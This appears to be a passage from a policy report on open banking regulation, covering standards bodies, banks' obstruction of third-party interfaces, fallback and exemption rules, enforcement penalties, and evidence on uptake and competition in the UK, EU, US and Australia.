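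Before the US had an open banking rule, banks, data aggregators and app companies had developed a private standard through a non-profit called the Financial Data Exchange (FDX). The CFPB set conditions for recognising a standard-setting body, including open participation, a balance of interests in its decisions and a right of appeal. It recognised FDX in January 2025 for five years.

The CFPB thus gained a standard that many firms already used, without having to write or fund one. But it gave up direct control, because it could withdraw recognition of the standard but not change a data field itself. It is hard to judge whether the conditions would have prevented large banks or aggregators from dominating FDX, because the rule stalled before any bank had to comply.

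### The UK's unfinished successor

OBL was meant to be temporary, but the standard and the directory need permanent maintenance. UK Finance therefore proposed a successor, which is still called by its placeholder name, "Future Entity". Its board would have had the chief executive, three independent directors, one consumer representative, two members from third parties, and two from banks and other account providers.

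When the CMA consulted on this plan in 2021, it worried that the chair might find it difficult to act against the interests of the nine banks, which would provide all the initial funding and could leave after three years. It also asked whether other banks that used the standard would benefit without paying.

The Treasury and three regulators formed a joint committee in 2022 to settle the matter, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later took over as lead regulator. The FCA's *Design of the Future Entity for UK Open Banking* (2025) describes a not-for-profit company that would set standards, run the directory, certify firms and monitor how well interfaces perform. It would report to the FCA but have no enforcement powers. The FCA also dropped an earlier plan for an interim body.

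The FCA broadly supported a funding model that would share fixed costs between banks and third parties and charge larger users more. Usage would be measured by the number of requests sent through the interfaces. Some respondents warned that this could encourage banks to limit access to cut their fees, and that the biggest payers might gain the most influence. Others wanted free access to the body's services for charities, consumer groups and academic institutions.

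The FCA cannot make anyone set up a standards body the way the CMA did in 2017. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the Treasury give the FCA new powers over open banking, but Section 15, *The FCA and financial services interfaces*, excludes that one. The industry has to create the body voluntarily.

In December 2025, the FCA's *process to establish a Future Entity* (2025) letter named two organisations that wanted the role, OBL and the Smart Data Group, and asked firms to choose between them. By May 2026, Innovate Finance (2026) and five other trade bodies were pressing the FCA for a timetable. They wrote that both a poll of their members and a scoring exercise run by KPMG had favoured OBL.

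Open Banking Limited then invited firms to join a group that would design the new body. It promised to act only as a neutral organiser and leave the decisions to the participants. Contributions started at £750 for small third parties and £1,500 for small account providers. Firms that joined late might find that the group had already made some decisions. bobsguide's *Ezechi Britton Appointed Independent Chair to Lead Design of UK Open Banking* (2026) reports that the steering group for the design got an independent chair in September.

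The legal framework was unfinished too. In a consultation on payments law that closed on 6 October 2026, the UK Government was still asking how the FCA should regulate the Future Entity and whether banks should be able to charge for access that they must currently provide free. By then OBL, which the banks had set up for a job of about two years, had existed for more than ten.

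## How did banks obstruct access while complying on paper?

A technical standard describes what an interface has to do, but each bank builds and runs its own interface. A bank can return the right data in the right format and still make customers log in twice, type an account number the bank already holds, and find their own way back to the third-party app. If a customer gives up halfway, the app gets no access to the data, even though the bank never refused it.

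The EU's technical rules anticipated such obstruction. Article 32(3) of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 forbids a bank's dedicated interface from creating "obstacles" to third parties' services. Its examples, which are not exhaustive, include extra registrations and extra checks of the customer's consent. The article doesn't mention intent, so a bank can break the rule through careless design.

### The European Banking Authority's Opinion of June 2020

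The rule took effect in September 2019, and banks and third parties soon disagreed about what counted as an obstacle. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafted the technical rules, responded with an Opinion on 4 June 2020. The practices it considered, which EBA (2020) summarises, included these:

| Practice | What the customer or third party experienced | When the EBA considered it an obstacle |
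|---|---|---|
| Forced redirection | The app had to send the customer to her bank's website or app to log in | Only if the bank made this harder than logging in directly, for example by adding screens or leaving out fingerprint login |
| Repeated authentication | The customer proved her identity twice for one task | If one check was enough, as when the app only read data or had already sent every detail of a payment |
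| Manual entry of account numbers | The customer typed her account number on the bank's own page | Whenever the bank required it |
| Extra consent checks | The bank asked the customer to confirm the consent she had given the app | Whenever the bank added its own check |
| Extra registration | A licensed third party had to sign up with the bank before connecting | If the process went beyond what a secure connection technically needed |
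| Two checks in a combined service | The customer approved access to her list of accounts, then approved a payment from one of them | Generally acceptable |
| Renewal every 90 days | The customer had to log in with her bank again or the app lost access | Acceptable, because the technical rules required it |

Redirection had been the most contentious of these, because it takes the customer out of the third party's app, sometimes in the middle of a purchase. The EBA allowed it but judged it against the bank's own login. If customers could open the bank's app with a fingerprint, they had to be able to do so when a third party sent them there. The bank then had to return them to the third party automatically.

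The rules on repeated authentication are more complicated. PSD2 requires "strong" authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. A national regulator asked the EBA about banks that required both proofs at login and only one more for a payment when customers paid directly, but required both proofs twice when they paid through a third party.

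The European Banking Authority's *Authentication process of the PSU with the ASPSP* (PSD2's terms for the customer and the bank) allowed banks to check a customer's identity twice when a third party first fetched a list of accounts and then started a payment. But a bank that let its own customers reuse the password from the first check should normally have let third parties' customers do the same. It could refuse if it could demonstrate that keeping the session open was technically impossible.

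The registration rule was harder to apply. A third party already has a certificate naming its regulator, but a bank's software may still need to issue the third party separate credentials. How much registration is technically necessary depends on how the bank built its system, which the bank understands better than the third party or the regulator does.

These practices continued after the Opinion, even though the EBA (2021) later called them a breach of law and told national regulators to act. In October 2025 ZNPay, a Czech company, asked the EBA about several practices it had seen. Some banks made customers choose between "retail" and "corporate" on an extra screen before logging in, which the banks' own apps did not require. The banks said they could not decide for the client which profile to use. The EBA's *Obstacle assessment of a mandatory client segment selection screen* (2026) rejected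 this defence because direct customers could log in without the screen.

ZNPay also described a more serious fault. When a customer approved a payment in her bank's app, the app confirmed success, but the bank didn't execute the payment unless she returned to the third party's app or website herself. The EBA declined to answer ZNPay's question about this in May 2026 because the Opinion already covered it. The EBA gave the same reason when ZNPay asked about banks that made customers tick separate boxes for account details, balances and transactions to grant a single consent.

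ZNPay did not name the banks or estimate how many did this, so its questions are weak evidence that the practices were common. But a third party was still asking about them more than five years after the Opinion, and then waited about seven months for a reply, or about eight for the question on the extra screen.

### How small steps lose customers

Together, these obstacles can turn away many users, even though each may look trivial in isolation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank adds five steps to the process of connecting an app, and 90% of the users who reach each step complete it. Only about 59% (0.9⁵) would finish, so the app would lose 41% of the people who wanted to use it. Real losses would be less regular, because someone who has completed four steps may be more determined to complete the fifth.

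In the UK, OBL, then known as OBIE, counted 6.1 million requests for consent to read account data at the nine banks between May 2018 and July 2019. Customers authorised 4.9 million of them, or about 80%. The other 20% must include people who changed their minds, so poor design by banks can explain only part of the loss.

The 90-day renewal had a larger effect because it recurred. OBIE's *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication* cites a third party with many users that reported losing about 13% of its active customers every 90 days. At that rate, about 57% would remain after four renewals, or roughly a year. Open Banking Expo reports a trade association's estimate that 20% to 40% of customers are lost at each renewal, which would leave between 41% and 13% after a year. Both estimates came from parties that wanted the rule changed, and assuming a constant rate probably overstates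 later losses. Still, losing even 13% of customers every 90 days would be a serious problem for a business that depends on repeat use.

Renewals also made open banking look more widely used than it was. OBIE estimated that about 2.3 million of the 4.9 million authorised consents came from existing customers reconnecting after 90 days.

Regulators, not banks, created this requirement because they wanted customers to reconsider from time to time whether an app should still have their data. The FCA later moved the task to the third party, which now asks customers every 90 days whether they want to continue, without sending them back to each bank. This change removed much of the inconvenience while keeping most of the protection.

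### Late delivery in the UK

The simplest way to restrict access is to provide it late. Six of the nine British banks told the CMA that they would miss the January 2018 deadline for some accounts. Chen (2017) counted five, with extensions ranging from a few weeks to a year. RBS and Nationwide satisfied the CMA by early March 2018, but Santander did not do so for one subsidiary until September 2021.

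A second round of delays concerned "app-to-app" login, which was due on 13 March 2019. It lets a customer approving a request on her phone go straight from the third party's app to her bank's app, identify herself there, often with a fingerprint, and return. Without it, she typically has to log in through a web page. OBIE's *Improving Customer Journeys* (2020) found a direct correlation between offering app-based login and the share of customers who completed their consent.

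Bank of Ireland, Danske Bank, HSBC, Lloyds and Santander missed this deadline. On 1 April 2019 the CMA issued each with directions, which are legally binding instructions to a particular firm. The other four banks had delivered on time or early, according to OBIE's *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019).

HSBC had warned the Trustee in October 2018 that some of its brands would be six months late. The Trustee responded by monitoring HSBC more closely. OBIE's *Trustee Directions to HSBC Group (HSBCG)* (2018) put the number of customers potentially affected at 3.5 million. All of them could still use open banking in the meantime, but without the convenient login. By March, HSBC's business accounts were also delayed.

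Lloyds gave much less warning. According to the CMA's *Directions to LBG*, the bank told the Trustee on 13 February 2019, a month before the deadline, that it expected to finish its personal accounts by 23 April and its business accounts by 31 May. Six weeks later it moved those dates to 21 May and 28 June.

The CMA's *Directions to HSBCG issued under the Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* required HSBC to hire an outside firm from the Trustee's list to check its plans and report on its progress. HSBC paid the firm, but the firm worked for the CMA and could report to it without showing HSBC first. Two senior managers also had to sign HSBC's progress statements. The CMA lifted the Lloyds directions in August 2019, HSBC's a year later, and Bank of Ireland's in June 2023, more than four years after the deadline. A bank may have finished the work before the CMA confirmed it, so these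 dates may overstate the delays somewhat.

### Missing information and unreliable interfaces

An interface can also launch on time but leave out information that third parties need. When a shop accepts a card, it learns almost immediately whether the payment will go through. The Payments Association's *Responses for the SWG Ecosystem Strategy Sprint* (2022) complained that bank-to-bank payments gave no comparable certainty, because the bank might accept an instruction and reject the payment later. A shop that didn't know the payment would fail could not offer the customer another way to pay, and a customer who thought she had paid a bill might incur a penalty.

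Vague error messages caused a similar problem. If a bank reports only that a request failed, the third party cannot tell whether the customer mistyped her password, hit a payment limit or met a fault in the bank's system. It therefore doesn't know what to tell her or what to fix.

OBIE's 2020 guide to customer journeys also warned banks against slow pages, excessive downtime, and switching off an old version of an interface before third parties had properly tested the new one. Third parties were at fault too, sometimes sending customers back and forth between several firms. Some also made customers repeat the whole consent process every 90 days when the standard offered a shorter renewal. A low completion rate alone therefore does not show that a bank is at fault.

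### When degrading access pays

A bank required to open its data has to help firms that may take its business. A budgeting app might warn a customer before she pays an overdraft charge, or show her a better savings rate elsewhere. A payment app might let her pay without her card, so her bank would lose the card fee.

A supplier that must give competitors access at a regulated price can still lower the quality of that access, which economists call "sabotage". Much of the theory comes from the study of telephone companies that had to connect competitors to their networks. Sabotage raises competitors' costs or makes their products worse, so some customers stay with the supplier. The main restraint is that the supplier also sells access, so it loses revenue when competitors buy less of it.

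A simple condition captures this. Degrading access pays when:

**profit protected > (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + access revenue lost**

A hypothetical bank could protect £1 million of annual profit by giving third parties a poor interface. It expects a 10% chance of a £5 million penalty, an expected cost of £500,000. If third parties get access for free, the bank has no access revenue to lose, so degrading the interface gains it £500,000. If the bank instead earned £600,000 a year from third parties and would lose all of it, the total cost would be £1.1 million, more than the profit it protected.

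In the UK and most of Europe, banks earned no fees from the required access because they could not charge for it. Penalties therefore mattered more, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had no power at the time to fine a bank for breaching its order. Allowing fees would have given banks a reason to encourage access, but also another way to keep third parties out, as critics of JPMorgan's fees later argued in the US.

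A regulator can give banks a reason to comply without fining them. Bank of Ireland expected to be about eight months late with its first interface, and the CMA's *Directions to BoI* (2017) barred the bank from launching or promoting any service that used the other banks' data until it complied. A bank under this restriction cannot benefit from other banks' data while withholding its own. The Trustee later threatened HSBC with a similar restriction, which could have stopped it from signing up new customers to its own open banking products.

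The condition leaves out the money a bank saves by building a cheap interface or building it late, which gives the bank a reason to underinvest even if it sees no third party as a threat. The condition also leaves out customers who would choose a bank because it works well with their apps, which gives the bank a reason to invest more.

### The banks' defence

Banks had a reasonable argument that some friction prevented fraud. UK banks owed refunds for unauthorised payments, and many had also signed a voluntary code, the Contingent Reimbursement Model, under which they refunded many victims whom criminals had tricked into sending money. Banks therefore had a financial reason to add warning screens, which cost very little, because a missed scam could cost them the whole payment.

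Charlotte Crosswell, then the UK Trustee, thought the code had led many banks to overreact. *UK open banking needs a new home* (Wilson, 2023) quotes her 2023 report on "blanket (not risk-based) warnings" and low payment limits. Wilson's employer, TrueLayer, sells open banking payments and would gain from higher limits. But Crosswell's account also shows a weakness in parity. Banks applied the same limits to third parties as to customers' direct transfers, yet those limits were too low for some large purchases that shoppers would otherwise have made by card. Simmons & Simmons' *Open Banking updates* (2023) reports that others in the UK reviews of that period disagreed about how much friction was justified.

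Banks also used old systems as a defence, and Santander's subsidiary Cater Allen is the clearest example. It had about 40,000 business accounts on a system that Santander was replacing, and Santander planned to deliver open banking through the new one. The CMA's *Variation to Directions to Santander* shows that Santander missed target dates in January 2019 and at the end of June, August and November. Santander blamed problems in testing and said that rushing the move would put customers at risk. It had moved 15,000 customers by the end of 2019, and had sent all 40,000 a written apology. The CMA still called the failure serious, because businesses still on the old system had no access to open banking.

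Banks could also complain that the rules were unclear. The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90 day reauthentication* points out that the same legal text required banks both to add strong authentication and to avoid creating obstacles. JD Supra's *When is an obstacle not an obstacle* observes that what one side considers an obstacle, the other considers an "essential security measure". Two months after the 2020 Opinion appeared, members of Latvia's finance industry association, Latvijas Finanšu nozares asociācija, still had questions, which the association sent to its regulator in *Par EBA viedokli*.

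Banks were paying for access that third parties got for free, and features kept being added to the UK timetable, which even the Trustee called "ambitious and challenging". A bank that did the minimum might have been protecting its profits from competitors, or just limiting what it spent on a service that earned it nothing.

The argument over cost and security had started before the technical rules were final. In 2017 the European Commission wanted to let third parties use the customer interface as a fallback if a bank's dedicated interface failed. Banks wanted to keep third parties on the dedicated interface, where the banks could limit what each one saw. The EBA also opposed the fallback, partly because banks would have to pay to maintain two interfaces and partly for security reasons. Angus McFadyen of the law firm Pinsent Masons told Out-Law that APIs were better for security but that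 screen scraping was more flexible and already in wide use.

An alliance of 73 fintech companies, newer banks and industry groups supported the Commission, arguing in FF News' *EBA's Response Undermines Objectives of PSD2* that a fallback would give banks a reason to build good interfaces. The sabotage condition supports this argument, because a bank protects little profit by degrading its dedicated interface if third parties can switch to the customer interface whenever the dedicated one works badly. The final rules kept a fallback, with exemptions for some banks.

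### Telling obstruction from poor engineering

The public evidence does not show how much of the UK delay was deliberate. Four of the nine banks met the March 2019 deadline, including Allied Irish Bank, one of the smallest, so the work was possible. But HSBC had to change several brands, and the banks had started with different systems. Newer, app-only banks also had higher rates of completed consent, which could be because they had modern software, because they had fewer established products to protect, or both.

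The features that banks delayed are more suggestive of obstruction. In December 2018 the Trustee told OBIE that Bank of Ireland, Danske and HSBC each faced delays of up to six months in app-to-app login for payments, although most other features in that release would be on time. At HSBC's main retail brand, app-to-app login for reading data was on schedule. Payment apps compete with cards, so a bank protecting its card income might well have given payments the lowest priority. But payments also carry more fraud risk and need more testing, so an honest engineering team might also have left them until last.

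Regulators could learn more by comparing how a bank maintains its dedicated interface for third parties with how it maintains its own app. If both fail at the same time, the bank probably has a general technical problem. If the bank repairs its app in an hour but leaves the dedicated interface broken for a week, it has prioritized its app, whether or not it meant to harm anyone. Fault records and repair times would show this, provided the regulator can check them against third parties' own measurements.

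A bank that adds a warning screen for security reasons should be able to show how much fraud the screen prevents, how many legitimate payments it stops, and whether customers see the same screen when they make equally risky payments directly with the bank. An AI developer that restricts an evaluator's access for security reasons could provide similar evidence.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of motive. They could show that managers rejected a simpler design because it would help competitors, or that engineers asked for staff and did not get them. The outside monitors at HSBC and Lloyds had a right to see confidential documents and question the people responsible, but their job was to assess whether the banks would meet the new deadlines, not why they had missed the old one.

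A bank's response to pressure can also indicate whether it is delaying deliberately. Bank of Ireland stayed under its 2017 directions until December 2018, three months after its planned completion date, even though it couldn't offer services using other banks' data during that time. This suggests that the bank was unable to comply sooner, but the evidence is weak if it had no such services planned.

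Whether a bank obstructed access deliberately matters most when a regulator chooses a remedy. A large enough fine could persuade a bank to stop deliberate obstruction, but it would not have made Cater Allen's new system ready any sooner. Under Article 32(3), a regulator does not need to prove motive to find a practice unlawful, and the EBA did not try to. It asked whether customers had a harder time than if they had gone to the bank directly, and expected the bank to justify the difference.

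## How was access enforced, and what did it achieve?

The EU relied mainly on a fallback that let third parties use a bank's customer website if its dedicated interface failed. A bank with a good enough interface could ask its regulator for an exemption. The UK set deadlines and issued directions to banks that missed them, while Australia imposed small penalties. Banks built interfaces under all three regimes, but there is less evidence that the interfaces worked well, and even less that they made banking more competitive.

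### Parity with the bank's own website

Articles 30 to 36 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 set out the EU system. Under Article 32, a bank that builds a dedicated interface must ensure that it offers "at all times the same level of availability and performance" as the bank's customer interface, including technical support. The bank must set targets at least as strict as those for its customer interface and publish statistics on both interfaces every quarter. The national regulator must monitor the targets and stress-test the interfaces.

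With a parity standard, the regulator doesn't have to choose a numerical target, and the standard rises whenever a bank improves its own app. But a bank with an unreliable website may offer third parties an equally unreliable interface. The bank also collects the figures itself, and a quarterly average can hide a serious failure. An interface that is down for 11 hours in a 91-day quarter is still available 99.5% of the time, even if all 11 hours fall on the day most customers get paid.

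Article 32 separately bans obstacles such as a repeated login, but a regulator can't tell from the published availability statistics whether a bank is complying.

### When third parties could use the fallback

Article 33 covers what happens when a dedicated interface breaks down or performs worse than parity requires:

1. The third party detects the failure. It may presume a breakdown if the bank leaves five requests in a row unanswered for 30 seconds.
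2. It switches to the customer interface, where it must identify itself to the bank.
3. It takes only the data it needs for the service the customer requested. It must log what it accesses, inform the bank, and justify the switch if its regulator asks.
4. The bank and the third party each report the problem to their own regulator.
5. The third party returns to the dedicated interface once the bank has restored it.

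The third party may be reading the same pages as a screen scraper would, but the bank knows who it is and the regulator can inspect its logs.

An app can run the five-request test automatically, but the test detects unanswered requests better than poor service. A bank could argue that a prompt error message counts as a reply. Intermittent faults may also escape the test for a long time. If an interface ignored one request in five at random, an app would send about 3,900 requests on average, and lose nearly 800 of them, before five failures occurred in a row. Real faults tend to cluster, so the test would probably trigger sooner. The article also allows a third party to prove a breakdown in other ways.

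### How a bank earned an exemption

The EBA did not propose the exemption. The EBA's *Final report on guidelines on the exemption to the fall back* lists it among the amendments that appeared in the final version of the technical rules. Under Article 33(6), a national regulator, after consulting the EBA, had to exempt a bank from providing the fallback if its dedicated interface met four conditions:

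- It complied with Article 32, including parity and the ban on obstacles.
- The bank had designed and tested it to the satisfaction of third parties.
- Third parties had used it widely for at least three months.
- The bank had fixed any problems without undue delay.

The exemption was valuable to banks. Finologee's *PSD2*, an article from a company that sells compliance software to banks, points out that a bank without one would have to develop a compliant fallback and write substantial documentation for it. A bank that wanted to avoid this expense therefore had a reason to build an interface that third parties liked. Revoking an exemption also gives third parties another way to reach the data, which a fine cannot do.

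The hypothetical bank in the previous section could protect £1 million of profit by giving third parties a poor interface, against an expected penalty of £500,000. Suppose a fallback would let third parties keep 80% of the business they would otherwise lose. Degrading the interface would then protect only £200,000, which is less than the expected penalty, so it would no longer be profitable. If the regulator exempts the bank from the fallback, the protected profit returns to £1 million and sabotage is profitable again.

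A regulator therefore has the most influence before it grants the exemption. Afterwards, the bank has what it wanted, third parties have lost their alternative, and the regulator must show that something has gone wrong before it can act.

Some exemptions came very early. According to its *Dedicated interface* page, the Belgian bank Crelan received one on 10 September 2019, and third parties must use only the dedicated interface from that date. The technical rules took effect on 14 September, so any three months of wide use must have come before banks had to comply. The exemption also came about nine months before the EBA's June 2020 Opinion settled several disputes over what counted as an obstacle. Crelan's interface may have been good, but its regulator had to judge it with little experience of how such interfaces performed under the new rules.

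Third parties thought regulators had been too generous with exemptions. nocash.ro, a Romanian payments site, published an article complaining that many banks had received exemptions even though their interfaces contained common obstacles. The wording closely matches material from Tink, a Swedish company that connects apps to banks and would benefit from fewer exemptions. The EBA's later findings support the claim that obstacles persisted, but not necessarily the claim about how many exempt banks had them.

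The FCA also treated certain banks as exempt under *Article 33 Contingency measures for a dedicated interface*, the UK version of the rule, if their home regulator in the EU had exempted them by the end of 2020.

### How a bank could lose its exemption

A regulator must revoke a bank's exemption if the bank breaches Article 32 for more than two consecutive weeks. The bank then has up to two months to provide the fallback. Even if the regulator acts immediately, third parties could lack a reliable route to the data for about ten weeks.

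At least one regulator seems to have been reluctant to act. The EBA's *Revocation of ASPSP's Exemption from the Contingency Mechanism* answers a question, submitted in 2024, about an interface that had prevented customers from starting payments for more than two weeks. The person asking had requested that the bank's exemption be revoked and complained of an "evasive response". The EBA confirmed that a regulator must revoke the exemption if the dedicated interface is generally unavailable for that long while the bank's customer interface still works. It is less clear what a regulator must do about a partial failure, such as an interface that loses a fifth of its requests for months. The question gives only the complainant's account and doesn't name the bank or the regulator.

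The fallback also discouraged some banks from improving their interfaces, although fintech companies had argued in 2017 that it would make banks build better ones. The EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on its technical advice* (2022) found that some banks with dedicated interfaces were making too little effort to improve them and were relying on the fallback instead. Some small and medium-sized banks offered only an adapted customer interface.

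The two positions are compatible. A fallback puts pressure on a bank if third parties can switch to it easily and serve their customers almost as well. If they must write and maintain separate code for each bank's website, a bank loses little by making them use the fallback. The EBA was not neutral, having opposed the fallback from the start, but it did have reports from national regulators. It recommended requiring a dedicated interface from nearly every bank and dropping the fallback, assuming the interfaces would have improved by the time a new law applied.

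### The call for action in February 2021

By early 2021, many banks had removed the obstacles that the EBA had identified, but some had not. In its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on supervisory actions* (2021), dated 18 February, the EBA asked national regulators to assess the banks they supervised, act by 30 April against any that still had obstacles, and set each of those banks a deadline for removing them. The first action could be as mild as a warning. If a bank missed its deadline, the EBA expected "more effective" measures, such as revoking its exemption or fining it.

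30 April was therefore a deadline for regulators, not for banks. Tink's *What the EBA putting its foot down on PSD2 API obstacles* (2021) presented it as the date by which the EBA wanted the obstacles removed, which made the Opinion sound stricter than it was. A regulator could comply by writing to a bank on 29 April and giving it another six months to remove the obstacles. The EBA also depended on national regulators for enforcement, although it promised to monitor them and address inconsistencies.

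In its 2022 advice, EBA reported that national regulators had taken measures to get the obstacles removed. But it also concluded that the obstacles had lasted so long, and had needed so much intervention, that they had delayed and reduced the competition PSD2 was meant to create. The regulators gave several reasons for their difficulties:

- They needed staff who understood the technical specifications of bank interfaces.
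- Supervision took a great deal of time and money.
- The law was too general about what an interface had to be able to do.
- Without a common standard, they had to assess many different interfaces.
- Some countries had few third parties, so regulators there heard little about how the interfaces worked in practice.

Supervisors therefore bore part of the cost that the EU had avoided by not running a central standards body. A bank that used the same interface in several countries could receive different assessments from the national regulators.

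It is hard to tell how often regulators carried out the threats in the 2021 Opinion. In 2022 the EBA proposed a central database of national sanctions, which suggests that there wasn't one. Only regulators would have had access to it, so a third party deciding whether to complain would still not have known what had happened to earlier complaints.

Regulators also could not stop banks from making access inconvenient in ways the rules allowed. Some banks required customers to log in again every 90 days, others more often, and some each time a third party accessed the account. All of these practices were lawful because the rules let banks relax the login requirement but did not oblige them to. In April 2022, the EBA therefore proposed changing the rule so that banks would normally have to wait 180 days before asking for a new login.

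### Penalties and performance tests elsewhere

| Regime | What the regulator can check | What can happen to a bank that fails |
|---|---|---|
| **EU, under PSD2** | Whether the dedicated interface performs as well as the customer interface | Loss of the exemption, or a fine under national law |
| **UK order** | Whether each bank delivers agreed features on time | Directions, an outside monitor, and limits on the bank's own open banking services |
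| **Australia** | Whether banks share the required data accurately and on time | Penalty notices or court proceedings |
| **2024 US rule** | Whether the interface responds properly to at least 99.5% of requests each month | Action by the CFPB |
| **New EU regulation, as proposed in 2023** | Parity, plus a list of prohibited obstacles | Fines of up to 10% of annual turnover, and daily penalties |

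The UK's system set named deadlines, and the CMA published its directions and its correspondence with the Trustee, so third parties and journalists could find out which banks were late and by how much. Such publicity costs a regulator almost nothing, but it works best on large banks with reputations to protect. The CMA could also have gone to court to enforce the order. It had no general power to fine firms that breach market orders until Parliament granted one in 2024, when most of the open banking work was over.

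Australia's competition regulator can issue infringement notices, which let a firm avoid court by paying a set penalty without admitting a breach. Bank of Queensland paid A$133,200 after allegedly failing to start sharing customer data on time. In 2025, National Australia Bank paid A$751,200 over four notices alleging that it had left out credit limits or given inaccurate ones when accredited firms requested them.

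The second penalty is larger, but it is still less than an hour's profit for National Australia Bank, which makes about A$7 billion a year, or roughly A$800,000 an hour. A penalty that small is unlikely to change what a bank does if poor access protects a meaningful share of its business. It might still work if the fault was cheap to fix, or if the bank cared more about the publicity than the penalty. The credit limit case also shows that an interface can respond on time with the wrong data, which availability statistics would miss.

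The US rule set a fixed floor instead of relying only on parity: banks had to answer at least 99.5% of requests properly each month, regardless of how well their own websites worked. A bank that received a million requests in a month could therefore fail on at most 5,000. It would also have had to publish its rate every month. A fixed floor is simpler to enforce than a comparison, but a bank that has reached it has no legal reason to improve. The floor also doesn't account for how failures are distributed, and 5,000 failures matter much more if they all affect one small app. The rule stalled before any bank had to meet the floor.

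The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the new EU regulation allowed for much larger penalties than Australia's. In addition to fines, regulators could charge a firm up to 3% of its average daily turnover for each day that a breach continued. Daily penalties suit obstruction because a firm pays more the longer it delays. In 2022, the EBA had advised against a common system of sanctions, arguing that it might not produce consistent results because national administrative law differed so much and often moved so slowly. This worry remains reasonable, since the same national regulators will have to apply the new regulation with the same shortage of technical staff.

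### Banks built the interfaces

In the UK, the first deadline was January 2018, and the CMA declared the work "substantially complete" in January 2023. The CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision* set a fairly low standard, requiring only a majority of the nine banks to have delivered the last items. Six had done so: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest and Santander.

The main feature still missing was the variable recurring payment. A customer approves it once, and a third party can then move varying amounts between her own accounts, for example to put spare money into savings. In January 2023, Danske Bank was still testing the feature, while Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Bank had not started building it. Allied Irish had met the March 2019 deadline for app-to-app login, which larger banks missed, so delivering one feature on time did not reliably predict delivering the next on time.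 The CMA told all three banks to finish as soon as feasible and said it would take enforcement action if necessary.

*Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (Murray and Buckenham, 2025), a research note the FCA published in October 2025, summarises work by two consultancies and describes the programme as completed. It reports about 13.3 million active UK users in March 2025. A user counts as active if a third party used a connection to their account that month, or if they made at least one open banking payment. The CMA counted just over six million users in June 2022, so if the two counts are comparable, the number of users roughly doubled in under three years.

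Legal mandates also seem to have led to more interfaces in other countries. Babina and colleagues found in the 2022 version of their study that bank APIs were twice as common in countries with open banking policies as in those without, and that more comprehensive policies were associated with more APIs. This comparison between countries can't rule out that governments adopted policies where banks were already building interfaces.

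In Australia, banks built interfaces that hardly anyone used. A 2024 review by the consultancy Accenture, commissioned by the banks' trade association, estimated that banks had spent A$1.5 billion on the Consumer Data Right since 2018. At the end of 2023, three and a half years after data sharing began, only 0.31% of bank customers had an active arrangement. The association wanted lighter rules and had an interest in making the scheme look expensive, but even half that amount would be a lot to spend on so few users. In the UK, more than 10% of consumers who used digital services were using open banking after four and a half years.

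Several differences between the two countries could explain the gap. British third parties could initiate payments from the start, while Australian firms could only read data. Australian apps could also keep using screen scraping, which many already relied on and which did not require accreditation, so apps that could get the data more cheaply this way had little reason to apply. Detailed rules may have improved privacy and security for the customers who used the scheme, but they also raised costs for firms that might have attracted more customers.

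### How well the interfaces worked

User numbers are a poor measure of quality, because customers may put up with a poor service if it is the only one available. The UK has better information on quality than most countries, since OBL monitors the nine banks' interfaces and publishes performance figures. Its guidance is also meant to stop banks from disguising outages as maintenance. OBIE's *Change and communication management* asks banks to give at least five business days' notice of planned downtime, and warns them not to schedule so much that they miss their service targets. Banks should report all downtime, though OBIE does not expect a support ticket for an interruption of a few minutes.

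Such figures can show whether an interface is running and how often requests fail. To find out how many customers finish connecting an app, a regulator would also need completion rates from third parties, broken down by bank.

Results appear to have been worse in the rest of Europe. Almost three years after the technical rules took effect, the EBA found that some banks had put little effort into their interfaces. Murray and Buckenham report that the UK has a higher rate of adoption than many comparable European markets. The UK had a central standard and a Trustee with power over the largest banks, which probably helped. But it also started early and has a large fintech industry, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from enforcement.

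Even in the UK, many banks seem to have done what the law required and little more. Murray and Buckenham found that many account providers had no direct financial incentive to support open banking and often treated it as a compliance obligation. The EBA similarly thought that, in Europe, having to provide free access had discouraged investment in good interfaces.

### Whether access produced competition

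In its 2023 decision, the CMA called open banking "a major success in improving competition in retail banking" and cited the number of users as evidence. User numbers show demand for the services, but not whether banks cut their charges or lost customers. Better evidence would compare prices, switching or lending with what they would have been without the policy.

The European count of new firms has the same limitation. In May 2022 the EBA's register included 400 third-party providers that were not banks. That is a substantial number for a type of business that EU law did not regulate before PSD2, but some would already have been operating without a licence, and a licence doesn't show that a firm has many customers.

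Babina and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence on entry. The 2024 version of their study covers venture capital investment in fintech companies between 2011 and 2021. They limited the main analysis to 21 countries where their data source, PitchBook, had recorded at least five fintech deals between 2000 and 2010, because its coverage of other countries was poor. These countries accounted for 91% of all venture capital deals.

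Because countries adopted open banking at different times, Babina and colleagues could use a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in investment after a country adopts a policy with the change over the same period in countries that have not. They compared countries within the same region and controlled for venture capital in other industries, so that a general investment boom would not look like an effect of open banking.

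They estimated that adoption increased the logarithm of fintech deals by 0.31 and the logarithm of money invested by 0.87, which is about 36% more deals (e^0.31 ≈ 1.36) and 139% more money (e^0.87 ≈ 2.39). The median country had 19 fintech deals a year, worth $89 million in total, so the estimates imply about 7 extra deals and $125 million of extra investment a year.

Further checks support a causal interpretation. Before the policies, investment had not been rising noticeably faster in adopting countries than elsewhere. It then increased in lending, payments and several other areas that could use bank data, but not in cryptocurrency and other digital assets, which had little use for it. Policies that forced banks to share data drove the results. The 2022 version of the study found that relatively weak policies had no measurable effect.

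The study has important limits. Twelve of the 21 countries are European countries that applied PSD2, so the sample has fewer than 21 independent policy decisions. Governments may also have adopted open banking alongside other measures that helped fintech in particular, and controlling for investment in other industries would not fully remove the effect of those measures. The data end in 2021, when many of the policies were only a few years old. Above all, venture capital measures what investors expect, and a fintech company can raise money, fail to attract customers and close without having any effect on banks.

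The 2022 version found inconclusive evidence of direct effects on competition between banks, and little effect on the cost of sending money abroad or the number of people with bank accounts. The policies may have been too recent for such effects to appear. Still, the best cross-country evidence is stronger for the claim that open banking attracted new firms than for the claim that it made banking cheaper.

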